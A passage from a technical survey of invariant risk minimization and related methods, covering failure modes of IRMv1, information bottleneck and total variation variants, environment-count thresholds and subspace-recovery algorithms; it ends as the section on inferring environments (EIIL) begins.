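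Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer the graph from the data. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which, with a suitable kernel, is zero only for independent variables. With $E$ as the environment label, they compute three violations for a representation:

$$V_1 = \mathrm{HSIC}(\Phi, E \mid Y), \qquad V_2 = \mathrm{HSIC}(Y, E \mid \Phi), \qquad V_3 = \mathrm{HSIC}(\Phi, E).$$

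These conditions correspond to the anti-causal, confounded-descendant and confounded-outcome graphs. Training minimises the prediction loss and a weighted mix of the violations, and shifts the weight towards whichever violation is easiest to reduce. The idea is that a representation can meet the right condition and stay predictive, but must discard useful information to meet a wrong one. Behnam and Wang prove that the method finds the right graph if there is enough data and the environments differ in several specified ways. They also report that it recovered the true graph in simulations and, on Colored MNIST, beat methods that use a fixed condition.

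The environments must be varied. In the running example, $X_2$ is the only non-constant linear feature that meets any of the three conditions exactly. It makes $V_1$ zero and also predicts $Y$ very well. A method that looks for a condition it can meet would choose the effect $X_2$, as V-REx does, because neither training environment disturbs it.

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 earlier results on recovering hidden variables from data follow from one scheme. The researcher assumes that some property is the same across datasets and that mixing in any other variable would break that invariance. The property need not be causal, but the researcher has to know which datasets share it.

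All these methods fail if the environment changes the label directly, which is the case that Slavutsky and Blei handle with a random shift for each hospital. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, their model is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x, \gamma_e) = \sigma\left(\beta^\top f(x) + \gamma_e\right), \qquad \gamma_e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma_e$ is the hospital's shift. If the shared score $\beta^\top f(x)$ is 2 and $\tau$ is 2, the probability falls from 88% for a typical hospital to about 78% after averaging over $\gamma_e$.

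Averaging never changes which diagnosis is more likely, because positive and negative shifts are equally probable. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from training, where $\gamma_e$ can absorb differences between hospitals that would otherwise distort $f$. The model assumes that these shifts are unrelated to the inputs and only raise or lower the score, so it does not cover a hospital that gives a particular symptom more weight than others do.

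## How the practical IRM objective can miss the invariant predictor

Suppose that the environments meet IRM's assumptions, and that the average of $Y$ given some set of features really is the same in all of them. Training with IRMv1 will find the predictor based on those features only if four more claims hold:

1. A predictor with no gradient penalty is invariant.
2. A predictor with a very small penalty is nearly invariant.
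3. The invariance constraint rules out predictors that use spurious features.
4. Gradient descent on a finite sample reaches the right minimum of the objective.

Each of these claims can fail, and most of the later versions of IRM are attempts to repair one of them.

### A predictor with no penalty that is not invariant

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, as Wang and Veitch later did. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape $X_1$ equals $Y$ with its sign flipped with probability $\alpha$, and the colour $X_2$ equals $Y$ with its sign flipped with probability $\beta_e$. Only $\beta_e$ varies between environments.

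Kamath and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from the original 0.25 to 0.1 and set $\beta_e$ to 0.2 and 0.25 in training. The shape is now the better predictor in both training environments, so the problem looks easier. The invariant predictor is $0.8X_1$.

To find out which predictors have no penalty, take squared error and a predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, and write $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$. The gradient is zero in environment $e$ when

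$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2.$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. One possibility is that $w_2 = 0$, and then $w_1$ is either 0 or $a$. These are the zero predictor and the invariant one. The other possibility is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied this derivation after Kamath and colleagues found the solutions numerically. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the extra solutions are $0.625X_1 \pm 0.331X_2$. The one with the plus sign has the lowest training risk of the four, so the IRMv1 solution approaches it as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

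| Predictor | Squared error, $\beta_e = 0.2$ | Squared error, $\beta_e = 0.25$ | Squared error, $\beta_e = 0.9$ (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: $0.69X_1 + 0.25X_2$ | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Invariant: $0.8X_1$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1 as $\lambda \to \infty$: $0.63X_1 + 0.33X_2$ | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

(Kamath and colleagues report half the squared error. Their figure for ERM in the test environment, 0.28, is slightly below the 0.30 that their predictor implies.)

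IRMv1 does worse on the test than ERM because it puts more weight on the colour. Raising $\lambda$ makes this worse, since the weight rises from 0.25 at $\lambda = 0$ towards 0.33.

The next table shows how such a predictor can have zero penalty. It compares the prediction with the average of $Y$ for two of the four possible inputs. The other two rows would be the same with all signs reversed.

| Input | Prediction | Average $Y$, $\beta_e = 0.2$ | Average $Y$, $\beta_e = 0.25$ | Average $Y$, $\beta_e = 0.9$ |
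|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 1$ | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |
| $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$ | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The prediction is too high when shape and colour agree and too low when they disagree. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying every prediction by the same number would reduce the risk, and the two errors cancel exactly in that check. They also cancel in the test environment, where the predictions are badly wrong. IRM's original constraint would reject this predictor because the average of $Y$ for a given prediction changes between environments.

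More training environments don't help. The gradient is linear in $\beta_e$, so if it is zero at two values, it is zero at all of them. IRMv1 would return the same predictor from any number of environments with $\beta_e$ below 0.28.

All three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$, so they give the same yes-or-no answers and are right 90% of the time in every environment. The failure affects only the confidence of the predictions. The extra solutions exist only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above 0.854, so the problem did not appear in Colored MNIST, where $\alpha = 0.25$. Under cross-entropy, Kamath and colleagues found the same failure for $\alpha$ below 0.077.

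They also trained neural networks on coloured digits with the new probabilities, 100 times with random settings. IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, but the two had about the same test loss, whereas the exact solutions suggest that IRMv1 would do worse. IRMv1 fell behind ERM more clearly in a network that processed the greyscale digit and the colour separately, a design closer to the two-input model.

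The obvious fix is to let the final predictor be any function. In the two-input problem, $0.8X_1$ and zero are then the only invariant predictors, and any two different environments are enough to exclude the rest. The game-theoretic version of IRM allows nonlinear classifiers, but its accuracy oscillated in training. Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring only that $w$ come within some $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible risk in each environment, which would also tolerate sampling noise, but they leave open how to implement this.

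### Choosing between two invariant predictors

Even the full constraint can select the wrong predictor if more than one satisfies it. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average of $Y$ is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. The average given both inputs varies between environments, so an invariant predictor can use either input but not both.

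The distribution of $X_1$ is the same in every environment, but the environment determines how often $X_2$ is zero, and a zero carries no information about $Y$. If $X_2$ is rarely zero in training, $0.3X_2$ has the lower training risk and IRM selects it. In environments where $X_2$ is almost always zero, the squared error of $0.3X_2$ rises to 1, no better than always predicting zero, while the error of $0.3X_1$ stays at 0.94.

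The gap is small, but the example is still a problem for IRM because the training environments reveal every invariance. An invariant relation to the target does not imply an invariant risk. Requiring the joint distribution of $Y$ and the features to be constant would solve the problem here, but it would make the task impossible whenever the label's frequency differs between environments, so Kamath and colleagues regard it as too strict.

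### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

In practice, training never reaches a penalty of exactly zero, so it matters whether a tiny penalty guarantees near-invariance. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that it does not. Their model has hidden features of two kinds. The label $Y$ is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise, and then

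$$Z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(Y\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad Z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(Y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad X = f(Z_c, Z_e).$$

The invariant features $Z_c$ have the same mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment, while those of the spurious features $Z_e$ depend on the environment. The function $f$ turns both into the observed input, such as an image, and never maps two different sets of features to the same input. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore recover the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from each environment, so sampling noise does not affect the result.

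If $f$ is linear, the exact IRM problem has the right solution provided there are more environments than spurious dimensions. For nonlinear $f$, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around $\mu_e$ and another around $-\mu_e$ for every training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's spurious features.
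2. If an input's spurious features lie inside one of the balls, let the representation output $Z_c$ and replace $Z_e$ with zeros.
3. If they lie outside all the balls, let the representation output both $Z_c$ and $Z_e$.
4. Apply the final predictor that ERM would learn from both kinds of feature.

The construction works because, in high dimensions, nearly all training points lie at about the same distance from their environment's mean. With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1, that distance is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. If the balls around the means have radius 38.7, fewer than 3 in 100 trillion training points fall outside them, by the bound that Rosenfeld and colleagues use.

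Suppose that the coordinates of every environment's mean, including a new environment's, are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Points from the new environment will typically be about 55 from the centre of every ball, because the squared distance adds up to roughly 3,000. Almost all of them therefore lie outside the balls, where the predictor uses the spurious features, even though the new environment comes from the same population as the training environments. The predictor would ignore these features only if the new mean were within about 22 of a training mean.

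If the spurious features point strongly enough in the opposite direction in the new environment, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small term for the points that still fall inside a ball. This part of the theorem assumes that ERM's weights on the spurious features are reasonably predictive in every training environment, which is usually the case when people use IRM.

This barely affects the penalty. Inside the balls the spurious features are zero, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. Only the fraction $p$ of training points outside the balls contributes, and because the penalty squares the gradient, it is proportional to $p^2$. Using the spurious features on those points also lowers the training risk by an amount proportional to $p$. When $p$ is tiny, $p^2$ is far smaller, so the false predictor can have a lower objective than the invariant one even when $\lambda$ is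 very large.

The gradient in this theorem covers all the weights of the final predictor, not just a single multiplier, so a stronger linear test would not help. The result also extends to V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between environments. The invariant predictor has the same risk in every environment of this model, and the false predictor matches it on all but a fraction $p$ of the training data. The false predictor's error rates can then differ between environments by at most $p$, so their variance is at most $p^2/4$. The rest of the theorem describes how the false predictor behaves, so it holds whatever the training objective.

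The theorem proves that a bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. The representation in the proof switches abruptly at the surface of each ball, and an ordinary network might learn something smoother. Still, the theorem shows that a low training objective is not evidence of invariance far from the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM guarantees little in the cases Arjovsky and colleagues designed it for, where the new environment is far from the old ones. ERM already does reasonably well when the new environment is close to them.

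One possible fix is to assume more about the hidden features. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu and colleagues assume that, given the target and the environment, these features follow a distribution from a broad but specified family. They prove that one can then recover the features up to simple transformations and identify which of them directly cause the target. This would exclude a representation that behaves differently from one region to another. But because the features are hidden, it is hard to check whether their distribution belongs to the assumed family.

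### What exact invariance would guarantee

The balls construction violates the invariance constraint, if only by a minute amount. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask what follows if a predictor satisfies the constraint exactly. They divide the input into $X_1$ and $X_2$ and let the set of environments contain every distribution with the same $P(Y \mid X_1)$. They also use the stricter form of invariance, in which the whole distribution of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ is constant. For regression with squared error, they prove that the solution of the two-level IRM problem has the lowest possible worst-case risk under four conditions:

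- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training data cover all possible values of $X_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
- The density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous.

The central step is to show that a representation invariant across all environments can depend only on $X_1$. Suppose it gives different outputs for two inputs with the same $X_1$ but different $X_2$, say red and green. The set includes one environment where an input is red exactly when $Y$ is high, and another where it is red exactly when $Y$ is low. The output for the red input therefore implies that $Y$ is high in the first environment and low in the second, so the representation is not invariant.

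The theorem allows any continuous representation and assumes no particular SEM, so it is much more general than the linear results. But it depends mainly on its first condition, that whatever looks invariant in training is invariant everywhere. Toyota and Fukumizu say that sufficient conditions for this in their setting remain unknown. They also do not address IRMv1 or other approximate ways of solving the problem. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the counterexamples, which involve a weaker constraint or one that holds only approximately.

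For classification, they replace the last condition with the requirement that more than one label be possible at every value of $X_1$. The proof needs this because if all inputs with the same $X_1$ have the same label, no environment can link colour to the label among them. Clear photographs of cows fail the condition because the animal's shape determines the label.

### When the invariant features determine the label

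Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They call invariant features fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. They think most datasets labelled by people have such features, because labellers look at the object, not the background. Colored MNIST is an exception. Its makers flipped a quarter of the labels and then chose colours based on the resulting labels, so the colour contains information about the label that the digit lacks.

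The simplest example has an invariant feature $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ that is 0 or 1 and always equals the label. The spurious feature $x_{\mathrm{spu}}$ is also 0 or 1 and matches $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ with a probability that varies between environments. Consider the classifier that answers 1 when

$$x_{\mathrm{inv}} + 0.9\,x_{\mathrm{spu}} \ge 0.95.$$

The classifier is right for all four combinations of the two features, so its error is zero in every environment with these values. No other final classifier can do better, so this one satisfies IRM's constraint when the loss is the error rate. Even infinitely many such environments would not exclude it. But if a new environment contains $x_{\mathrm{spu}} = 2$, perhaps a more intense colour than any in training, the classifier outputs 1 when $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is 0.

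Whether this matters depends on the support of the features, meaning the set of values that they can take. Ahuja and colleagues prove three results for linear classification when the invariant features separate the two classes with a gap between them:

- If the invariant features can take values outside their training range, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible worst-case error.
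- If new environments contain only combinations of features that occurred in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, even with some weight on the spurious features.
- If only the spurious features can go outside their training range, a solution exists, but ERM and IRM can both miss it.

The first result reflects a difference between classification and regression. Suppose all the cattle labelled "adult" in the training data weigh more than 400 kg and all those labelled "calf" weigh less than 200 kg. A boundary at 250 kg fits these labels as well as one at 350 kg, but the wrong choice would misclassify 300 kg animals in a new environment. In linear regression, the target's numerical values determine the slope, which also holds outside the training range.

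For the case in which only the spurious features go outside their range, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a requirement that the predictor's output carry as little information as possible. Let $h^e$ be the entropy of the output in environment $e$, and $r$ the highest average risk that the user will accept. The new problem is

$$\min_{w,\,\Phi}\; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} h^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le r$$

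together with IRM's usual constraint on $w$. In the example, suppose that the two features match 90% of the time. A representation that keeps both has an entropy of 1.47 bits, and one that keeps only one of them has 1 bit. Keeping only the spurious feature would mean an error rate of 10%, so the representation with the lowest entropy and no errors is the invariant feature.

Entropy alone is not enough when the invariant features are only partly informative. A spurious feature can then be both simpler and more accurate in training, and the bottleneck would favour it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two requirements. They prove that the combination succeeds in both cases, provided that the invariant features stay in their training range in the classification problem and that there are enough environments in the regression problem. In practice, they add a penalty on the variance of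 the output to IRMv1:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 + \gamma\, \mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \right].$$

The variance serves as a proxy for the entropy because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all continuous distributions with a given variance, so a low variance limits the entropy.

The methods were tested on simulated classification problems, including one in which the invariant features are fully informative. The next table gives the error rates for that problem.

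| Method | Error, three environments | Error, six environments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| IRM | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| ERM with bottleneck | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| IRM with bottleneck | 0.00 | 0.43 |

With three environments, the bottleneck removed the errors with or without the invariance penalty. With six, combining the bottleneck with IRM was hardly better than IRM alone, although the combined method's theory covers this kind of problem. Ahuja and colleagues report a similar gap on COCO, a dataset of real images, and think better tuning would close it, though that would mean setting two penalty weights instead of one. Dropping the invariance penalty is risky. In another simulated problem, where the invariant features are only partly informative, IRM had an error of 0.14 with six environments, compared with 0.26 for ERM with the bottleneck.

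### Choosing λ with limited data

Kamath and colleagues found no principled way to choose $\lambda$. They point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings on Colored MNIST by maximising the lowest accuracy across the training and test environments, which gave IRMv1 an advantage over ERM. When Kamath and colleagues instead compared random settings, using squared error, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on the original problem. But the network with the lowest IRMv1 objective in training did notably worse on the test than always predicting zero, and a user without test data would have had no reason to avoid it.

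Sampling noise adds to the difficulty, because more environments mean more conditions and noise makes them inconsistent. In three training environments with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta_e = 0.1$, 0.2 and 0.3, the predictor $0.5X_1$ has no penalty. Kamath and colleagues altered the probabilities slightly, as a finite sample would. The values of $\alpha$ became 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and those of $\beta_e$ changed by 0.005 or less. After this change, only the zero predictor had no penalty in all three environments.

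For small $\lambda$, IRMv1 gave similar results on the exact and altered environments. As $\lambda$ increased, its solution on the altered environments jumped to zero. $\lambda$ therefore has to be large enough to remove the weight on the spurious feature but small enough to avoid discarding every feature. Kamath and colleagues expect that increasing $\lambda$ at a suitable rate with the sample size would recover the solution for unlimited data, but their first example shows that this solution can itself be wrong.

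Even with two inputs and squared error, ordinary optimisers sometimes stopped at the wrong local minimum, so Kamath and colleagues calculated all the candidate solutions directly for their plots.

Optimisation can be slow even when it leads to the right answer. In the example where $x_{\mathrm{inv}}$ equals the label, gradient descent on the ordinary training loss (ERM) eventually reduces the spurious feature's weight to a negligible share. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that, when the features match 90% of the time, the ratio of spurious to invariant weight is still at least 0.09 under ERM by the time the bottleneck penalty has reduced it to 0.001. Their calculation omits the invariance penalty, and they leave the analysis of both penalties together to future work.

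### Networks that memorise their training data

A large network can reduce the penalty to zero without learning anything invariant. For squared error, each training example's contribution to the derivative in IRMv1 is a multiple of its prediction error, $\Phi(x_i) - y_i$. If the network has memorised every label, all these errors are zero, so the training risk and the penalty are also zero, and the objective is at its lowest possible value whatever features the network used. Under cross-entropy, the penalty approaches zero as the network becomes more confident in the memorised labels. An example with a correct score of 5 contributes about 0.03 to the average derivative, and one with a score of 10 less than 0.001.

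Estimating the penalty from two independent batches doesn't prevent this, because the network has memorised both. The problem would show up on held-out examples, where the errors are not zero. Memorisation is a particular risk in the setting Arjovsky and colleagues intended IRM for, because image networks often have more parameters than there are training examples.

Several variants of IRM try to limit the effect of memorisation. Sparse versions train only some of the network's weights, which leaves less capacity for memorising. Bayesian versions compute the penalty from a distribution over plausible final predictors instead of a single one fitted to the sample. Multi-objective versions treat the training risk and the invariance penalties as separate goals and adjust the balance between them during training, which reduces the dependence on a fixed $\lambda$. But a sparse network may still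 be large enough to memorise, and a Bayesian method depends on how well it approximates the distribution. Changing the balance between goals doesn't help if a network can meet them all perfectly by memorising the training data.

### Total variation and a learned penalty weight

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, connect IRM to image restoration. Total variation measures how much a function changes in all, and engineers minimise it to remove noise from images. Lai and Wang treat the risk as a function of the final predictor $w$ and show that IRM's penalty is a form of total variation based on squared gradients. They propose using absolute gradients instead, because in image restoration this version is better at removing noise while keeping sharp edges. The objective becomes

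$$\min_{\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}_w\left[R(w \circ \Phi)\right] + \lambda \left(\mathbb{E}_w\left[\,\left|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)\right|\,\right]\right)^2,$$

where the averages over $w$ play the part of averages over environments.

This changes how much large violations count relative to small ones, but not which predictors have zero penalty. The average absolute gradient and the average squared gradient are both zero exactly when the gradient is zero in every environment. If $w$ is a single multiplier, as in IRMv1, the predictor $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$ therefore has zero penalty under either version.

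Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the penalty weight $\lambda$ with a learned function $\lambda(\Psi, \Phi)$ that has its own parameters $\Psi$. Training alternates between changing $\Phi$ to lower the whole objective and changing $\Psi$ to raise the penalty. Under mild conditions, any solution is what they call a semi-Nash equilibrium, in which $\Psi$ maximises the penalty for the given $\Phi$, and $\Phi$ minimises the objective when $\Psi$ is always set to its maximising value for that $\Phi$.

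They also prove that the training algorithm converges for suitable step sizes, but this is little evidence that the result is good. The theorem sets the length of step $k$ to $1/k^p$, with $p$ greater than 1. The step lengths then have a finite sum, so the parameters must converge whatever the objective is. With $p = 2$, $\Phi$ can never move further than about 1.64 from its starting point. The theorem does not show that training converges to an equilibrium.

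Wang and colleagues report that the learned weight improves on the fixed one "in most situations". Learning the weight removes the need to choose $\lambda$ by hand, but the weight can only multiply the existing penalty. If a network has memorised its training data, or if errors cancel in the gradient, the penalty is zero whatever the weight.

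## How many environments are needed, and what to do when they are unlabelled

Even an exact solution of IRM's original problem can rely on spurious features if there are too few environments. Suppose, in the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, that there are two spurious features, each with variance 1 for a given label. When the label is +1, their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. When the label is −1, the signs are reversed. Each feature is more informative in one environment than in the other, so neither is invariant. But their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. In a new environment where the means for label +1 are −2 and −1, a classifier that used the sum would usually predict the wrong label.

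More examples from the same two environments would only confirm that the sum is stable across them. A third environment with means of 2 and 2 would show that the sum is not stable in general, because its mean there would be 4. No weighted sum of the two features is stable across all three. The limiting factor is therefore the number of environments, since each suitable new one rules out some false solutions. Theorists usually assume unlimited data from each environment and ask how many environments a method needs, a number they call its environment complexity.

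Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, drops the assumption of unlimited data and argues that the number of examples needed per domain falls as the number of domains grows, down to a fixed minimum. A minimum is plausible, but the theorem behind it cannot hold as stated. The theorem bounds how much worse a single classifier does in training than the best classifier for each domain, and the bound shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. But if two domains give opposite labels to the same inputs, any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, however many examples there are.

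### Two thresholds for linear IRM

Arjovsky and colleagues prove their theorem for a target $Y = Z_1\gamma + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the hidden variables $Z_1$. The $d$ observed inputs $X$ are a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$, which may be related to $Z_1$ and the noise in any way. Let $\Phi$ be a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent directions of the input. If $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor across the training environments, that predictor is invariant across all environments, provided that the training environments lie in "linear general position". This requires more than

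$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

environments and, for every non-zero vector $x$,

$$\dim \operatorname{span}\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[X^e X^{e\top}\right]x - \mathbb{E}\left[X^e\varepsilon^e\right]\right\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} > d - r.$$

Let $u$ be the input weights that give $Z_1\gamma$, let $v$ be the weights of the predictor that IRM found, and set $x = v - u$. The expression in braces is then half the gradient of the squared error in environment $e$. Invariance requires $\Phi$ to map this gradient to zero in every training environment, so all the gradients lie in the null space of $\Phi$, which has $d - r$ dimensions. If $v$ differed from $u$, general position would make the gradients span more than $d - r$ dimensions, which is impossible, so the predictor must use the right weights, $u$.

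Spanning more than $d - r$ dimensions takes at least $d - r + 1$ environments. The term $d/r$ arises because the condition must hold for every $x$ at once. With $m$ environments, the gradients for a given $x$ fit into $d - r$ dimensions only if $r(m - d + r)$ equations hold, and $x$ has only $d$ coordinates to satisfy them. If $m > d - r + d/r$, there are more equations than coordinates, so a solution exists only for exceptional environments.

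With $d = 10$ inputs and $r = 5$, the theorem requires more than 7 environments. With $r = 9$ it requires more than 2.1, so three are enough. A representation that keeps more directions needs fewer environments, but researchers can't choose the rank freely, because the representation must also discard the spurious directions. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the theorem does not specify the rank of the IRM solution, so it gives no guarantee for that solution.

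They prove a sharper result for their Gaussian classification model. Suppose the observed input is a linear function of the hidden features, and $d_s$ of those features are spurious. Then, apart from exceptional arrangements of the environments, the exact solution of linear IRM is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if the number of environments $E$ exceeds $d_s$. If $E \le d_s$, some representation satisfies the constraint and has lower risk than the invariant predictor, but uses $d_s + 1 - E$ spurious dimensions. In the opening example there is $2 + 1 - 2 = 1$ such dimension, the sum of the two features. A predictor that uses only spurious features can also satisfy the constraint, and it has lower risk than the invariant predictor wherever the spurious relation is strong enough.

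The next table compares the two thresholds when the representation keeps exactly the invariant dimensions.

| Input dimensions | Invariant dimensions | Spurious dimensions | Environments required by Arjovsky and colleagues | Environments required by Rosenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 911 | 901 |

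Image benchmarks usually offer three to five training domains. Researchers hold out one domain and train on the rest, which leaves three in PACS and five in Rotated MNIST. Under Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold, three environments can rule out at most two spurious dimensions, and five at most four. If photographs had 100 spurious dimensions, linear IRM with five environments could still use 96 of them.

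IRM sometimes works with fewer environments. It succeeds on Colored MNIST with two training environments, which fits with the dataset having a single spurious feature, the colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also simulated regression problems with ten causes and ten effects. Their theorem requires more than 12 environments for these problems, but IRM estimated the weights well from three, which is why they call the theorem pessimistic. For nonlinear representations, however, even many environments may not help, because a predictor can look invariant near the training data and use spurious features everywhere else.

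### Stronger assumptions in place of more environments

Some methods need fewer environments because they assume more about how the environments differ. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the same Gaussian model but avoid IRM's difficult optimisation. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

1. In each environment, average the inputs of all examples with label +1.
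2. Find the directions in which these averages differ between environments. Only the spurious features have means that vary, so these directions are spurious.
3. Project the data onto the directions in which the averages do not differ, and train an ordinary linear classifier on the result.

The averages from $E$ environments can differ in at most $E - 1$ directions, so ISR-Mean needs $d_s + 1$ environments, as IRM does. A second algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only two because it compares covariances. Write the input as $X = AZ_c + BZ_e$, with invariant features $Z_c$ and spurious features $Z_e$. The covariance of the inputs with a given label is

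$$\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top.$$

Subtracting one environment's covariance from the other's cancels the first term and leaves a multiple of $BB^\top$, which reveals all the spurious directions at once. This saving assumes that all the spurious features share one variance, which differs between the two environments. If a new scanner made some artefacts more variable and left others unchanged, the difference would reveal only the artefacts that became more variable.

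Classes can also substitute for environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends the method to $k$ classes and shows that about $d_s/k + 1$ environments are enough. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. For regression, where there are no classes to compare, the number is again $d_s + 1$.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of environments needed to the order of $\log d_s$. Its algorithm divides the environments into small groups. In each round, it takes a new group and keeps the largest set of directions in which the covariance of inputs sharing a label is the same across the group. Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining spurious dimensions, so doubling $d_s$ adds roughly a constant number of environments. Using a new group each time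 matters because a combination of spurious features that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next.

This guarantee assumes that each environment's spurious covariance contains a random component, independent of those in the other environments. Like conditional matching, it also assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution within each class across environments, an assumption that can exclude true causes. Chen and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM can fail under these assumptions when there are no more environments than spurious dimensions. They also mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but they consider it too dependent on the exact model to be useful.

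*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify a whole causal graph with any number of variables, even if the causal relations are nonlinear. Suppose $X_1$ causes $X_2$. The method measures how the slope of the log-density in each variable changes between the base environment and each auxiliary one, and divides one change by the other. For $X_2$, the parts that depend on the causal mechanism cancel, so the ratio depends only on the noise in $X_2$, which is independent of $X_1$. The ratio for $X_1$ depends on both noise terms and is generally not independent of $X_2$. Testing whether each ratio is independent of the other variable therefore identifies the cause.

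The theorem requires the researcher to have measured all the variables, with no hidden common causes and no selection of the data. The noise terms must also be exactly computable from the variables, and the distribution of every noise term must change. If the target is one of the variables, its noise must change too, which ICP forbids. The result is therefore useful for tables of meaningful variables but not for pixels. The experiments use only synthetic data.

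### Diversity and number

Having many environments does not help if they all vary in the same way. In the opening example, a hundred environments would not rule out the sum of the features if the two means added up to 3 in every one.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that a large shift between training domains helps even ERM, and that this explains why ERM sometimes matches methods designed for new domains. They trained networks on two versions of Colored MNIST. When colour and label disagreed in 10% of images in one training environment and 20% in the other, ERM's accuracy in the usual test environment was 28.3%. When they changed the 20% to 50%, it rose to 49.5%. IRM improved from 15.2% to 57.4%. (The first of these IRM figures is far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for the same rates, so the training settings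 probably matter a great deal.)

The improvement in ERM does not show that diversity helped it. ERM pools the data, so environments with disagreement rates of 10% and 50% are equivalent to two equally large ones with rates of 30%. For ERM, the change was that the colour's average reliability fell from 85% to 70%, below the digit's 75%. Zheng and Teng's regression experiment has the same problem. They increased the range of noise in an effect of the target, but this also raised the noise's average variance from 2 to 15.5. The weight that pooled least squares gives the effect falls from 0.33 to 0.06, exactly as it would in a single environment with variance 15.5.

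Their general theorems don't settle the matter either. They bound the error of an estimate produced by any method, and the bound can become small when there are many domains and they are far apart. Such a bound cannot hold in general, because a classifier that ignores the data remains wrong however much the domains differ.

Diversity does matter to methods that compare environments, because they can't detect that a relation is unstable if it doesn't vary across the training environments. To test this separately from diversity's effect on ERM, a researcher would have to keep the pooled distribution fixed and vary only how it is divided into environments.

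### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Many datasets have no environment labels at all. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method, known as EIIL, that constructs environments from pooled data. It has three steps:

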